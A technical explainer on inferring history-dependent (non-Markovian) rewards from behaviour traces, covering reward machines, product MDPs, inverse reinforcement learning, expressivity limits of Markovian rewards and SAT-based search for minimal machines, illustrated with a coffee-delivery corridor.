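# Inferring what a history-dependent reward pays for from traces of behaviour

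## The problem: which behaviour does a reward depend on?

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number, the reward, after every step and learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. Textbook theory assumes that the reward for a step depends on that step alone, but in many ordinary tasks it also depends on earlier steps. For example, a courier earns a fee on arrival only if they have brought the parcel. Such a reward is called history-dependent, or non-Markovian. Often nobody has written down the rule that determines the reward, so the problem is to recover it from a record of what some agent did, which may or may not include the rewards it collected.

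A corridor of three cells shows the difficulty. The left cell (C) has a coffee machine, the middle cell (n) is empty, and the right cell (O) is an office. An agent can step left or right, and stepping into an end wall leaves it where it is. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the office with coffee it has fetched since its last delivery, and 0 for every other step. If it walks n, O, n, C, n, O, n, O, the rewards for its seven steps are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0.

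The step from the middle cell into the office occurs three times in that walk, with rewards of 0, 1 and 0, in that order. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) calls this a reward conflict, which occurs when two entries in the record have the same state, action and next state but different rewards. Any function of the current step alone must assign the same reward all three times. The average, one third, minimises the squared error but is wrong each time.

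### Decision processes and histories

The standard model of an agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a finite set S of states (the three cells), a finite set A of actions (left and right), transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), a reward function r(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ, usually below 1 so that later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that, given the present state and action, the earlier history is assumed not to affect what happens next. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. An optimal policy maximises the expected discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯.

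In the corridor, the agent's movement is Markovian because where it lands depends only on where it stands and which way it steps, but the reward is not Markovian. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) defines reward functions in a way that covers both Markovian and non-Markovian rewards. The reward function R takes the whole trajectory so far, s₀a₀s₁a₁…sₖaₖsₖ₊₁, and returns the reward for the latest step. A Markovian reward is the special case in which R depends only on that step.

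The idea goes back to planning research in the 1990s. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) studied decision processes with non-Markovian reward, such as a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody had asked for it. They pointed out two problems. First, the standard algorithms for MDPs use dynamic programming, which assigns a value to each state, but here a state's value depends on how the agent got there. Optimal policies therefore have to map histories to actions. Second, there are infinitely many histories, so nobody can write out the reward function as a list.

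Their way out was to enlarge the state with just enough memory to make the reward Markovian again. Sometimes that takes very little. To reward only the first achievement of a goal, as Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, observe, a single extra bit will do, which records whether the goal has already been true. Finding a small and sufficient memory by hand is hard in general, though. Bacchus and colleagues instead had the user describe the rewarded histories in a temporal logic of the past, and their algorithm built the enlarged process from the formula. The coffee reward fits in one line of that logic:

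O ∧ previously (¬O since C)

The formula is true at a step if the agent is in the office at that step and, as of the previous step, had visited the coffee machine and had not been in the office since. On the walk above, it is true only at the second visit to the office.

### Labels and reward machines

The formula refers only to the events C and O, not to cells, because a real environment may have thousands of states, of which only a handful matter to the task. Work in this area therefore usually assumes a labelling function L, which maps each state to a label naming the task-relevant event true there. L makes little difference in the corridor, where each cell has its own label, but in a large building it would give every corridor and stairwell the label n. Some papers allow several events to be true at once, so that a label is a set of propositions, and some attach labels to transitions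 instead of states. One label per state is enough here.

A trace is a recorded sequence of visited states, together with the actions, labels or rewards wherever the record includes them. (Xu and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a sequence of labels paired with its sequence of rewards.)

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the logical formula with a small automaton, the reward machine, to speed up learning. They argued that somebody has to program the reward function anyway, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent, and an agent that knows a task has two stages can use that knowledge. In inference from traces, by contrast, the machine is unknown and has to be inferred from behaviour.

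A reward machine is a tuple (U, u₀, Σ, δᵤ, δᵣ), where U is a finite set of nodes, u₀ is the starting node and Σ is the set of labels. The function δᵤ takes a node and a label and returns the next node, and δᵣ takes the same inputs and returns a reward. The word "node" distinguishes the machine's states from the environment's states. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) also uses this word.

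The coffee machine here is an automaton with two nodes. In u₀ the agent has no coffee, and in u₁ it has some. Reading C in u₀ moves the machine to u₁ and gives a reward of 0. Reading O in u₁ moves it back to u₀ and gives a reward of 1. In every other case, the machine stays where it is and gives a reward of 0.

| Node | on C | on O | on n |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee) | go to u₁, pay 0 | stay, pay 0 | stay, pay 0 |
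| u₁ (coffee in hand) | stay, pay 0 | go to u₀, pay 1 | stay, pay 0 |

Along the walk n, O, n, C, n, O, n, O, the machine stays in u₀ for the first three labels, moves to u₁ on C, stays there on n, and returns to u₀ on the second O, giving the walk's only reward of 1. The machine is still in u₀ when the third O occurs, so the reward is 0.

The definition of a reward machine differs slightly between papers. Toro Icarte and colleagues (2018) attach a reward function over states and actions to pairs of nodes. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) attaches that function to individual nodes and adds terminal nodes, where the task ends. Both papers also define "simple" machines, which output a number instead of a function, and the machine for the coffee task is one of these. The coffee task in the original work is stricter than the one here, because the agent makes only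 one delivery and forfeits the reward if it steps on an office decoration on the way.

A reward machine with a single node can express any Markovian reward, given labels fine enough to tell the steps apart. With more nodes, it can also express any reward that depends only on which of a finite set of regular expressions the history matches, which allows sequences, loops, conditions and prohibitions. Reward machines cannot count without limit, as Toro Icarte and colleagues note. For example, a machine can give a bonus on every third delivery, but it cannot give each delivery a reward equal to the number of deliveries so far, because that would take a new node for every number.

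### The product of environment and machine

Once the machine is known, the reward conflict disappears. Pair each environment state s with each node u, and treat the pair (s, u) as the state of a new process, the product MDP. If the agent takes action a in (s, u) and lands in s′, the machine reads the label of s′, so the new pair is (s′, u′) with u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s′)). In symbols:

p′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise

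r′((s, u), a, (s′, u′)) = δᵣ(u, L(s′))

The right-hand side of the second line contains only u and s′, which both belong to the current step of the new process, so the reward is Markovian there. The step that gave rewards of 0, 1 and 0 has become two different steps. Moving into the office from (n, u₀) always gives a reward of 0, and moving there from (n, u₁) always gives 1.

The product has six pairs, but only four are reachable. Entering the coffee cell always puts the machine in u₁ and entering the office always puts it in u₀, so the agent is never in the coffee cell without coffee or in the office with it. This holds only if the label of the starting cell also updates the machine. Shehab and colleagues define the product this way, whereas in the original definition the machine first updates when the agent moves, so an agent that starts in the coffee cell begins without coffee. This small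 difference can distort a comparison between a learned machine and the true one.

Ordinary methods now apply. With γ = 0.9, the best plan in the corridor is to fetch and deliver coffee for ever, making one delivery every four steps. In the middle cell without coffee, going left is worth 2.36 and going right 1.91. With coffee, going right is worth 2.91 and going left 2.36. The best action in this cell therefore depends on the node.

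### Inferring a reward from behaviour

If the record contains the movements but not the rewards, the reward function has to be inferred from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of doing this, assuming that the behaviour is good under the reward function. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the question to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of an optimal control policy can recover the quadratic cost that it minimises. Economists took up related questions in the 1970s, and Ng and Russell formulated the problem for machine learning in 2000.

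Every IRL method needs a behavioural model, that is, an assumption about how the agent's policy depends on its reward. Perfect optimality is the obvious candidate and an awkward one. A perfectly optimal agent never takes an inferior action, so a single slip in the record would rule out the true reward. The usual remedy is a noisy expert, who mostly chooses well and sometimes errs. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the most popular version, in which the expert maximises its return plus a bonus for randomising:

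E [ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + λ H(π(· | sₜ)) ) ]

H is the entropy of the action probabilities, −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s), which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The weight λ, often called the temperature, sets how much the bonus counts. Under this objective every action has positive probability, so any demonstration is possible and slips can be modelled as random mistakes.

The policy that maximises the objective has a closed form, the softmax rule:

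π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/λ)

Here Q(s, a) is the action value, which is the expected reward for taking a in s plus γ times the expected value of the next state, including the entropy bonuses of later steps. The value of a state is V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/λ), a smoothed maximum over the actions. As λ shrinks to zero, the rule approaches strict maximisation.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) states that the solution is also unique. A classical MDP may have many optimal policies, so its reward may not predict a single behaviour, whereas with the entropy bonus each reward predicts exactly one. Many rewards can still lead to the same policy. For example, doubling both the reward and λ leaves the policy unchanged, so behaviour alone cannot reveal the reward's scale, and authors commonly set λ to 1. Economists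 derive the same softmax rule from models in which the agent chooses optimally but responds to random payoff shocks that the observer cannot see.

The entropy-maximising expert is closely related to the Boltzmann-rational expert, and the two often go by similar names. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) distinguishes them. The Boltzmann-rational expert applies the softmax to ordinary optimal action values, which leave out the entropy bonuses.

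For a history-dependent reward, the expert solves the same problem on the product MDP, so its policy is π(a | s, u). In this setting, which is that of Shehab and colleagues, the expert knows the node u but the observer does not. In the corridor with γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, the expert in the middle cell goes left 98.8% of the time without coffee and right 99.6% of the time with it. At λ = 0.5, these figures drop to about 69% and 76%. (A Boltzmann-rational expert at λ = 0.5 would show 71% and 75%, so the choice between the two models hardly matters here.) At λ = 0.1, an observer who ignores history and counts the moves out of the middle cell would find close to half going left and half going right, so a nearly flawless expert would appear to choose at random.

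### Three kinds of evidence

The most informative kind of record includes the rewards. The task is then to find a machine that, given the labels of each trace, outputs the recorded rewards. The agent doesn't have to be skilled. A random walker is in one respect a better source than an expert, because it sometimes reaches the office without coffee, and the zero reward recorded there shows that reaching the office is not enough. Xu and colleagues work in this setting, as do Hyde and Santos, who also drop the assumption that the labels are given.

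Demonstrations are traces without rewards, from an agent assumed to pursue the unknown reward well. A competent courier seldom enters the office empty-handed, so the traces contain few unrewarded visits to compare with rewarded ones, and the observer could not see the rewards anyway. The observer has to rely on the agent's choices, such as turning left in the middle cell after some histories and right after others. If the agent's policy depends only on the cell and the node, two histories followed by different behaviour in the same cell must have led to different nodes. How much a set of demonstrations can reveal therefore depends on how far the behavioural model holds.

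The remaining possibility is that someone judges a finished trace as a whole. The judgement may be a yes or no, a score, or a preference between two traces. Suppose a judge approves of n, C, n, O and rejects n, O, n, C. Both walks visit the same cells equally often, so no undiscounted sum of rewards per cell can separate them, and the order must matter. The learner still has to work out from many such judgements at which step the first walk earned its approval. Asking for these judgements can settle points that demonstrations leave open, but Gleave and Toyer note that it requires more mental work from the person who answers.

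### What the reward pays for and what the agent pursues

These records are evidence about different things. Traces with rewards are evidence about which behaviour the reward depends on, regardless of which agent produced them. Demonstrations are primarily evidence about the agent, and an observer can learn about a particular reward from them only by assuming that the agent pursues it competently. Verdicts on whole traces reflect the judge's standard, which the agent may not share.

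The corridor shows how the first two can differ. The best courier walks from end to end without pause. An agent that likes pacing and doesn't care about coffee would do the same, leaving identical traces. If the coffee machine is moved to the middle cell, the courier shuttles between the middle and the office, while the pacer still goes all the way to the left wall. An observer who had concluded "this agent delivers coffee" from the first set of traces would have been right about what earns the reward but possibly wrong about the agent.

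Whether the error matters depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two uses of IRL. A wrong account of the demonstrator's intentions is acceptable when the aim is to imitate the demonstrator, as long as the imitation works, but not when the aim is to learn those intentions. Cao and colleagues add a practical reason from economics to identify the specific reward agents respond to. Predicting what agents will do after their circumstances change requires that reward, and one that merely reproduces their present behaviour may fail.

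The assumption of competence is also doubtful, especially for people. Most IRL work assumes that the demonstrator discounts the future exponentially and is neutral about risk. As Skalse and Abate point out, behavioural research suggests that people are often sensitive to risk and discount hyperbolically, so their preference between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one can flip as both draw near. If a courier skips the coffee machine because it has a long queue, an observer using the wrong behavioural model may conclude that coffee was not part of the job.

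## What a reward on the present state alone cannot express

No function of the current step reproduces the coffee reward, but this does not show that the task needs memory. A different reward that depends only on the current cell, perhaps a small one at the coffee machine and a larger one at the office, might lead a learner to the same behaviour.

No such reward exists in the corridor. The courier turns left in the middle cell on some visits and right on others. If a Markovian reward makes this behaviour optimal, both turns must be optimal in that cell, so an agent that always turns left is also optimal. That agent walks between the coffee machine and the middle cell forever and delivers nothing. At best, a reward on cells can make the courier tie with agents that never deliver, which a reward of zero everywhere also does.

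### Tasks with no Markovian reward

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked how general this failure is. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she writes. Checking whether her reward captures the task requires a definition of "task" that doesn't already mention reward, and they offer three:

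- **A set of acceptable policies.** Every acceptable policy must have the same, optimal value from the starting state, and every other policy must have less. A looser version lets the acceptable policies differ in value as long as they all beat the rest.
- **An ordering of policies.** Alice ranks some policies above others, and their values must reproduce her ranking.
- **An ordering of trajectories.** Alice ranks trajectories of a fixed length, and their discounted returns must reproduce the ranking.

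The policies here are deterministic and depend only on the state. For each definition, Abel and colleagues prove that some task has no Markovian reward, and one small example serves for all three. Take two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₁ and a₂, and let every action lead to the other state. Write πᵢⱼ for the policy that takes aᵢ in s₀ and aⱼ in s₁. Alice wants Bob to use each action in exactly one state, so she accepts π₁₂ and π₂₁ and rejects π₁₁ and π₂₂. Starting from s₀, the value of a policy is

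V(πᵢⱼ) = ( r(s₀, aᵢ) + γ r(s₁, aⱼ) ) / (1 − γ²)

and therefore

V(π₁₂) + V(π₂₁) = V(π₁₁) + V(π₂₂)

If both acceptable policies scored higher than both rejected ones, the left side would be larger than the right. No choice of r can make it larger, so the task fails even the looser test. The returns of two-step trajectories add up in the same way. Abel and colleagues state that changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities doesn't help either.

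A more familiar example is the instruction "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where Alice does not mind which direction Bob picks. She accepts four policies, one for each direction, but no Markovian reward ranks those four above all the others. Whether Bob's move in one cell is acceptable depends on his moves in other cells, and a Markovian reward for one step cannot depend on those other moves.

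The same additivity gives a procedure for deciding whether a given task has a Markovian reward. Let ρ_π(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that policy π takes action a in state s. Then

V^π(s₀) = Σ ρ_π(s, a) r(s, a)

With the environment and the policy fixed, the ρ's are known numbers, so the value is linear in the unknown rewards. Given a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm computes ρ for each of them and for each "fringe" policy, meaning a rejected policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state. A linear program then finds the rewards that make ε as large as possible, where all acceptable policies must have equal value and every fringe policy must have a value at least ε lower. If the largest ε is positive, those rewards express the task, and otherwise no Markovian reward does.

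Checking the fringe is enough because a series of improvements, each changing the policy in one state, can turn any rejected policy into an optimal one. The series must pass through the fringe to reach the acceptable set, so the rejected policy is no better than some fringe policy. The procedure runs in polynomial time, but a variant that restricts the reward to finitely many values is NP-hard.

Abel and colleagues also ran the procedure on random tasks in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions, drawing 200 sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no Markovian reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. These fractions don't show how often practical tasks need memory, because the sets were generated at random rather than sampled from tasks people want done. *Online Learning of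 Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) suggests, plausibly but without a count, that non-Markovian tasks are the norm in practice, and points out that people describe many tasks as a series of milestones.

### What has to be true of a preference

A second line of work concerns which preferences a Markovian reward can represent. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) start from preferences between histories, or between lotteries over histories, and leave out the environment. They first assume the four classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The preference must be complete (it compares any two lotteries) and transitive. It must also satisfy independence, so that mixing two options with the same third option never changes which is better, and continuity, so that small enough changes in probability never reverse a strict preference. These axioms hold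 exactly when the preference ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u over histories.

A reward then follows at once. If h is the history so far and t is the next step, pay the utility that the step adds:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

This reward may depend on the entire history, so computing it may require complete memory. A Markovian reward needs a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. In terms of u, it requires that for any step t and any two continuations A and B,

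u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) ( u(A) − u(B) )

where γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may depend on the step. An earlier step may shrink the difference between two continuations, but it cannot create or reverse one. They prove that all five axioms hold exactly when u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), the usual discounted sum with a variable discount.

The coffee task violates the fifth axiom. For an agent that starts without coffee, the continuations n, O and n, C both earn 0, so their utilities are equal. If a visit to the coffee machine is added before each, C, n, O earns 1 and C, n, C earns 0. No value of γ(t) turns a difference of 0 into a difference of 1.

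Bowling and colleagues show that Alice's two-state task breaks the same axiom. They treat another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples differently, because in it Alice prefers one of two policies that differ only in what Bob does in a state he never reaches. The two policies produce identical histories, so on Bowling and colleagues' account the preference is not about outcomes, and no reward of any kind could capture it.

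### Goals that memory helps with, and goals that it doesn't

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, look at goals that people have in practice. They require a reward to rank all policies correctly, not only to pick out the best one. A designer can easily pick out one deterministic, memoryless policy by giving a reward of 1 for its action in each state and 0 for any other. But a learner in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the inferior ones correctly.

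Their first family of goals combines several rewards. They prove that a single Markovian reward can express such a combination only if the combination is equivalent to a weighted sum of the rewards. Except in degenerate cases, this rules out goals such as "maximise the lower of two total rewards" and "maximise safety first and use speed only to break ties".

The second family concerns risk. Many people would take a guaranteed 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing. Economists model this by applying a concave function to the total, so that each further unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate show that, if γ is at least 0.5 and two Markovian rewards rank all conceivable trajectories the same way, their returns differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant. No Markovian reward can therefore have a return that is a curved function of another's. The proof covers every sequence of states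 and actions, including those impossible in a particular environment. But they note that a curved transformation is possible in some environments, such as a branching tree that the agent descends only once.

The third family, called modal, concerns what the agent could do. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start". An ordinary reward can express this for any one known environment, but somebody has to work out which states the agent can return from. No single ordinary reward expresses it in every environment, unless the modal condition makes no real difference.

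Memory helps with some of these cases more than others. For risk, Bowling and colleagues point out that enlarging the state can remove the difficulty. If the state includes the total collected so far, the reward at each step can be the increase in the concave function of that total. But the total may take any number of values, and a reward machine has only finitely many nodes, so it cannot always store the total.

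Even a reward with complete memory cannot express some constraints. Bowling and colleagues give the example of maximising one expected total while keeping another from falling below zero. They show that this goal violates both independence and continuity, so no utility function over histories can represent it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar point about completeness, which is that a scalar reward cannot express goals that an agent regards as incomparable. A history-dependent reward also cannot express modal goals, because a record of what happened does not include what could have happened. If a demonstrator pursues goals of these kinds, an observer who fits a history-dependent reward to its behaviour is still using the wrong model.

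### The objection that a larger state solves the problem

An obvious objection to the counterexamples is that they all hold the description of the state fixed, when a designer could choose a larger state. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, Gaon and Brafman (2019) give the example of a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier and has not yet had it. This reward is non-Markovian if the state records only current requests and deliveries, but Markovian if the state also lists outstanding requests. Whether a reward is Markovian therefore depends on the choice of state.

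The objection is correct, and the product MDP is an instance of it, but it leaves open what to add to the state. Adding the entire history always works in principle. In the corridor, however, the agent can move to either of two cells at every step, so after 20 steps there are 2²⁰ possible histories, more than a million, although adding a single bit to the state would be enough. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) observes that the number of reachable histories can grow exponentially with the length of the task, and that even writing down a policy over them may be infeasible. An observer would also see almost every history only once, and could learn nothing about one from another.

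A simpler option is to remember a fixed window of recent states. Hyde and Santos cite game-playing systems that stack the last few video frames. In the three-cell corridor, a window of three cells is enough because every delivery ends with C, n, O. But if the corridor has a second empty cell, an agent with coffee can pace between the empty cells for any number of steps before delivering. No fixed window is long enough for every such delivery, although the two-node machine still handles them all. Recurrent neural networks can learn what to retain, but Hyde and Santos object that such models obscure how the rewards work, which is what an observer wants to find out.

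The state needs just enough added memory to allow step-by-step evaluation. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) looks for the coarsest augmentation that does this. A designer who knows the rule can write that memory down, but an observer has to infer it. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, treat it as the main unknown. Given a model of the environment and the expert's policy after each history, they look for the nodes, the transitions between them and the labels that trigger those transitions. The inference problem can therefore also be described as finding how to enlarge the state.

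### What different specification languages can say

The observer also has to choose a language in which to look for the rule. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares the expressive power of 17 ways of stating an objective, and notes that many reward-learning methods still assume a Markovian objective. The table lists the languages most relevant to history-dependent rewards.

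| Specification | Memory | Can state | Cannot state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on the current cell | none | be in the office | deliver coffee |
| Linear temporal logic on finite traces | finite | fetch coffee, then reach the office | complete a number of deliveries divisible by three |
| One accept-or-reject automaton | finite | complete a number of deliveries divisible by three | pay 1 for coffee and 2 for tea |
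| Reward machine | finite | pay 1 for coffee and 2 for tea | pay when A and B have occurred equally often |
| Machine with one counter | one unbounded number | pay when A and B have occurred equally often | retrace any route backwards |
| Machine with one stack | an unbounded pile of symbols | retrace any route backwards | pay when A, B and C have occurred equally often |
| Machine with two or more counters | several unbounded numbers | any rule that a computer program can check | rules that no program can check |

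Linear temporal logic describes sequences with operators such as "next", "until" and "eventually". The requirement to fetch coffee and then reach the office becomes

eventually (C ∧ eventually O)

which is true of the finished trace n, C, n, O and false of n, O, n, C. The logic can express order, but it cannot count in cycles, which is why deliveries in multiples of three defeat it. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) uses a stronger logic, linear dynamic logic, which adds regular expressions and so matches finite automata. It attaches a reward to each formula and names a drawback: the reward arrives only when the whole formula comes true, so a learner gets no guidance on the way.

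An accept-or-reject automaton moves between nodes as a reward machine does, but it outputs only whether it accepts the history so far. Hyde and Santos call such automata less expressive than reward machines because a task with several reward values needs several of them. This is true when comparing one automaton with one reward machine, but a set of automata, one for each reward value, can mark the same histories. The reward machine's advantage is therefore that it keeps the whole rule in one object.

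The languages can also be translated into one another. Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, note that a task can be written as a regular expression or in a variant of linear temporal logic and compiled into a reward machine. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) extends the approach to continuous measurements. The events its machines read are statements in signal temporal logic, a logic for real-valued signals. Standard reward machines cannot represent noisy rewards, because each transition gives a fixed reward. This limit is unrelated to memory, and *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) introduces a generalisation that removes it.

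### The ceiling of finite memory

No reward machine with finitely many nodes can implement the rule "give a reward when A and B have occurred equally often". Suppose a machine with k nodes did. Among the k + 1 histories consisting of one A, two A's, and so on up to k + 1 A's, two must end in the same node. Call their lengths i and j, with i smaller than j. If i B's then follow each history, the last B should earn a reward in the first case, where the counts are equal, and nothing in the second. But the machine gives the same reward in both cases, because it started from the same node and read the same labels.

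*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to a reward machine. A transition can raise or lower a counter, and the machine can test whether a counter is zero. Three nodes and one counter are then enough to track whether A and B have occurred equally often. The nodes stand for "equal", "A ahead" and "B ahead", and the counter holds the size of the lead minus one. If A is ahead and the counter is at zero, the next B makes the counts equal, so the machine gives the reward and returns to "equal". The paper's example is a task that requires some number of A's, then a B, then the same number of C's, which no reward machine can express without counters. With two counters, an automaton can simulate any computer program.

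Counters make learning harder because the product MDP must include the value of each one. Bester and colleagues bound that value by the length of the episode times the largest increase in one step. With three cells, three nodes, 100-step episodes and one counter that rises by at most one per step, the product has up to 900 states, compared with nine for a three-node reward machine.

Varricchione and colleagues propose an intermediate option, a machine with a single stack (a pile of symbols that can change only at the top). In their maze task, an agent must find a treasure and return to the exit by the same route. The machine stores the agent's moves on the way in and removes them in reverse order on the way out. The number of possible stacks grows exponentially with the length of the episode, but the agent often doesn't need to see the whole stack. In the maze, the top symbol alone determines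 the next move back.

The limit on what reward machines can express matters less when inferring from traces, because any finite set of traces with consistent rewards fits some reward machine. A machine with enough nodes can count as far as the longest trace requires. No finite record can therefore prove that a rule needs a counter, though there is weak evidence for one if the smallest machine that fits keeps growing as the traces get longer.

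### Memory for the reward and memory for the surroundings

An agent may also need memory because it cannot see everything that affects what happens next. Suppose the office door stays shut until somebody presses a button beside the coffee machine, and the state records only the agent's cell. Stepping right from the middle cell then leads into the office only if the button has been pressed. The reward could be 1 for reaching the office, which is Markovian, yet the best first move is to go left to press the button. Unlike in the coffee task, it is the transitions that depend on history, not the reward.

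Bester and colleagues describe regular decision processes, in which transitions and rewards may both depend on history in ways a finite automaton can track. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) uses one hidden automaton for everything and treats the reward as part of what the agent observes. This is convenient for prediction, but it does not separate the memory the task requires from the memory the door requires. For this reason, some inference methods fit one machine to the rewards and another to the movements.

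Demonstrations alone may not show whether history affects the reward or the environment. Suppose the episode ends when the agent reaches the office. A competent agent that knows about the door walks left, presses the button and walks right, and never tries the door while it is shut. A coffee courier takes the same path. Shehab and colleagues rule out this ambiguity by assuming that the observer knows the environment's transition probabilities and that these depend only on the current state and action. Any effect of history on the expert's choices must then come from the reward. If the assumption is false, the inferred machine may include the door's behaviour as if it were part of the task.

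## Finding the smallest machine that explains observed rewards

When a record contains both labels and rewards, the task is to find a reward machine that outputs the recorded rewards when given the recorded labels. A machine that does this for every trace is called consistent with the traces. Xu and colleagues write this condition as A(λ) = ρ for a machine A and a trace with labels λ and rewards ρ.

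An observer can build a machine consistent with the traces by giving every distinct beginning of a trace its own node, unless two traces show different rewards after identical labels. The resulting tree reproduces the observed rewards but gives no predictions for other sequences. Most methods therefore look for a minimal machine, meaning one with the fewest nodes among those that fit. A machine with few nodes has to treat many histories alike, so evidence about one history also applies to others. However, several minimal machines may fit the same traces, and the true machine may be larger than all of them.

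Finding a minimal machine is hard in general. Xu and colleagues point out that deciding whether some machine with at most k nodes fits a given set of traces is NP-complete, which follows from a 1978 result by Gold on finite automata. A proposed machine is easy to check by running it on the traces, but no known method always finds one in time polynomial in the size of the data. The number of candidates also grows very fast. With k nodes and m labels, there are k^(km) ways to connect the nodes. For three labels, there are 64 ways with two nodes and about 30 billion with five.

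### Narrowing down the coffee machine

Suppose an agent in the corridor produces the trace nOnCnO with rewards 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, where the first 0 belongs to the starting cell. The first visit to the office earns 0 and the second earns 1. A machine with one node must give the same reward on both visits, so the true machine has at least two nodes.

Sixteen of the 64 ways to connect two nodes fit this trace. One is the coffee machine, which gives a reward for O after C. Another gives a reward on every second visit to the office, regardless of coffee. A second trace, nOnO with rewards 0, 0, 0, 0, rules out that machine because the second office visit earned no reward.

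Eight ways remain, including four strange ones in which every n flips the machine to its other node. One of these four gives a reward at the office whenever the number of n's since the last office visit is even. In the first trace, the agent passes through one n before the first visit and two before the second. In the second trace, it passes through one before each visit. The rule therefore fits both traces, although it has nothing to do with coffee.

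The trace nnO with rewards 0, 0, 0 rules out all four, but it requires a corridor with two empty cells. In the three-cell corridor, an agent could instead walk into the wall of the office, producing nOO with no reward. An observer can also exclude these machines by assumption. The non-stuttering assumption is that repeating a label never moves the machine again:

if δᵤ(u, ℓ) = u′, then δᵤ(u′, ℓ) = u′

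A machine that flips on every n violates this. The assumption is reasonable when the time spent in a place doesn't matter, but it would be wrong for a task such as "press the button twice".

Four ways to connect the nodes still fit after nnO. They disagree about whether a delivery uses up the coffee and whether a second visit to the coffee machine cancels the first. Two more traces settle these points:

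| Trace added | Its rewards | Ways left | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| nOnCnO | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 16 | any machine with one node |
| nOnO | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | a reward on every second office visit |
| nnO | 0, 0, 0 | 4 | counting the n's |
| nOnCnOnO | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | coffee that never runs out |
| nCnCnO | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | a second C that cancels the first |

Two of the five traces contain no reward, but they narrow the set of candidate machines as much as the others do. The non-stuttering assumption makes the third and fifth traces unnecessary.

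### Turning the search into a logic problem

There are too many possible larger machines to list, so Xu and colleagues describe searching with a SAT solver. This program decides whether any assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. The search checks for a consistent machine with one node, then with two, and so on. The first machine found is minimal, because the solver has already ruled out every smaller size.

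Neider, Gaglione and colleagues (2021), in *Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a non-Markovian Environment*, write the formulas out in full. They use three families of variables:

- d(p, ℓ, q) is true if label ℓ takes the machine from node p to node q.
- o(p, ℓ, r) is true if reading ℓ in node p gives the reward r.
- x(λ, q) is true if the machine is in node q after reading λ, where λ is the beginning of a recorded trace.

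Some of the constraints make the variables describe a proper machine. For each node and label, exactly one d and exactly one o must be true, and before reading anything the machine must be in u₀. The other constraints tie the machine to the data. Wherever a trace contains the beginning λ followed by label ℓ with reward r, the formula requires, for all nodes p and q,

x(λ, p) ∧ d(p, ℓ, q) → x(λℓ, q)

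x(λ, p) → o(p, ℓ, r)

The first line moves the machine along the trace, and the second makes it give the recorded reward.

With the trace nOnCnO and a single node, the machine is in u₀ before both visits to the office. The second line then makes both o(u₀, O, 0) and o(u₀, O, 1) true, which the constraints forbid, so the solver finds no solution. With two nodes, the formula has 38 variables and many solutions. The solver can return any of them, so the method does not favour the coffee machine over "every second O" at this stage.

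### Learning a machine while acting

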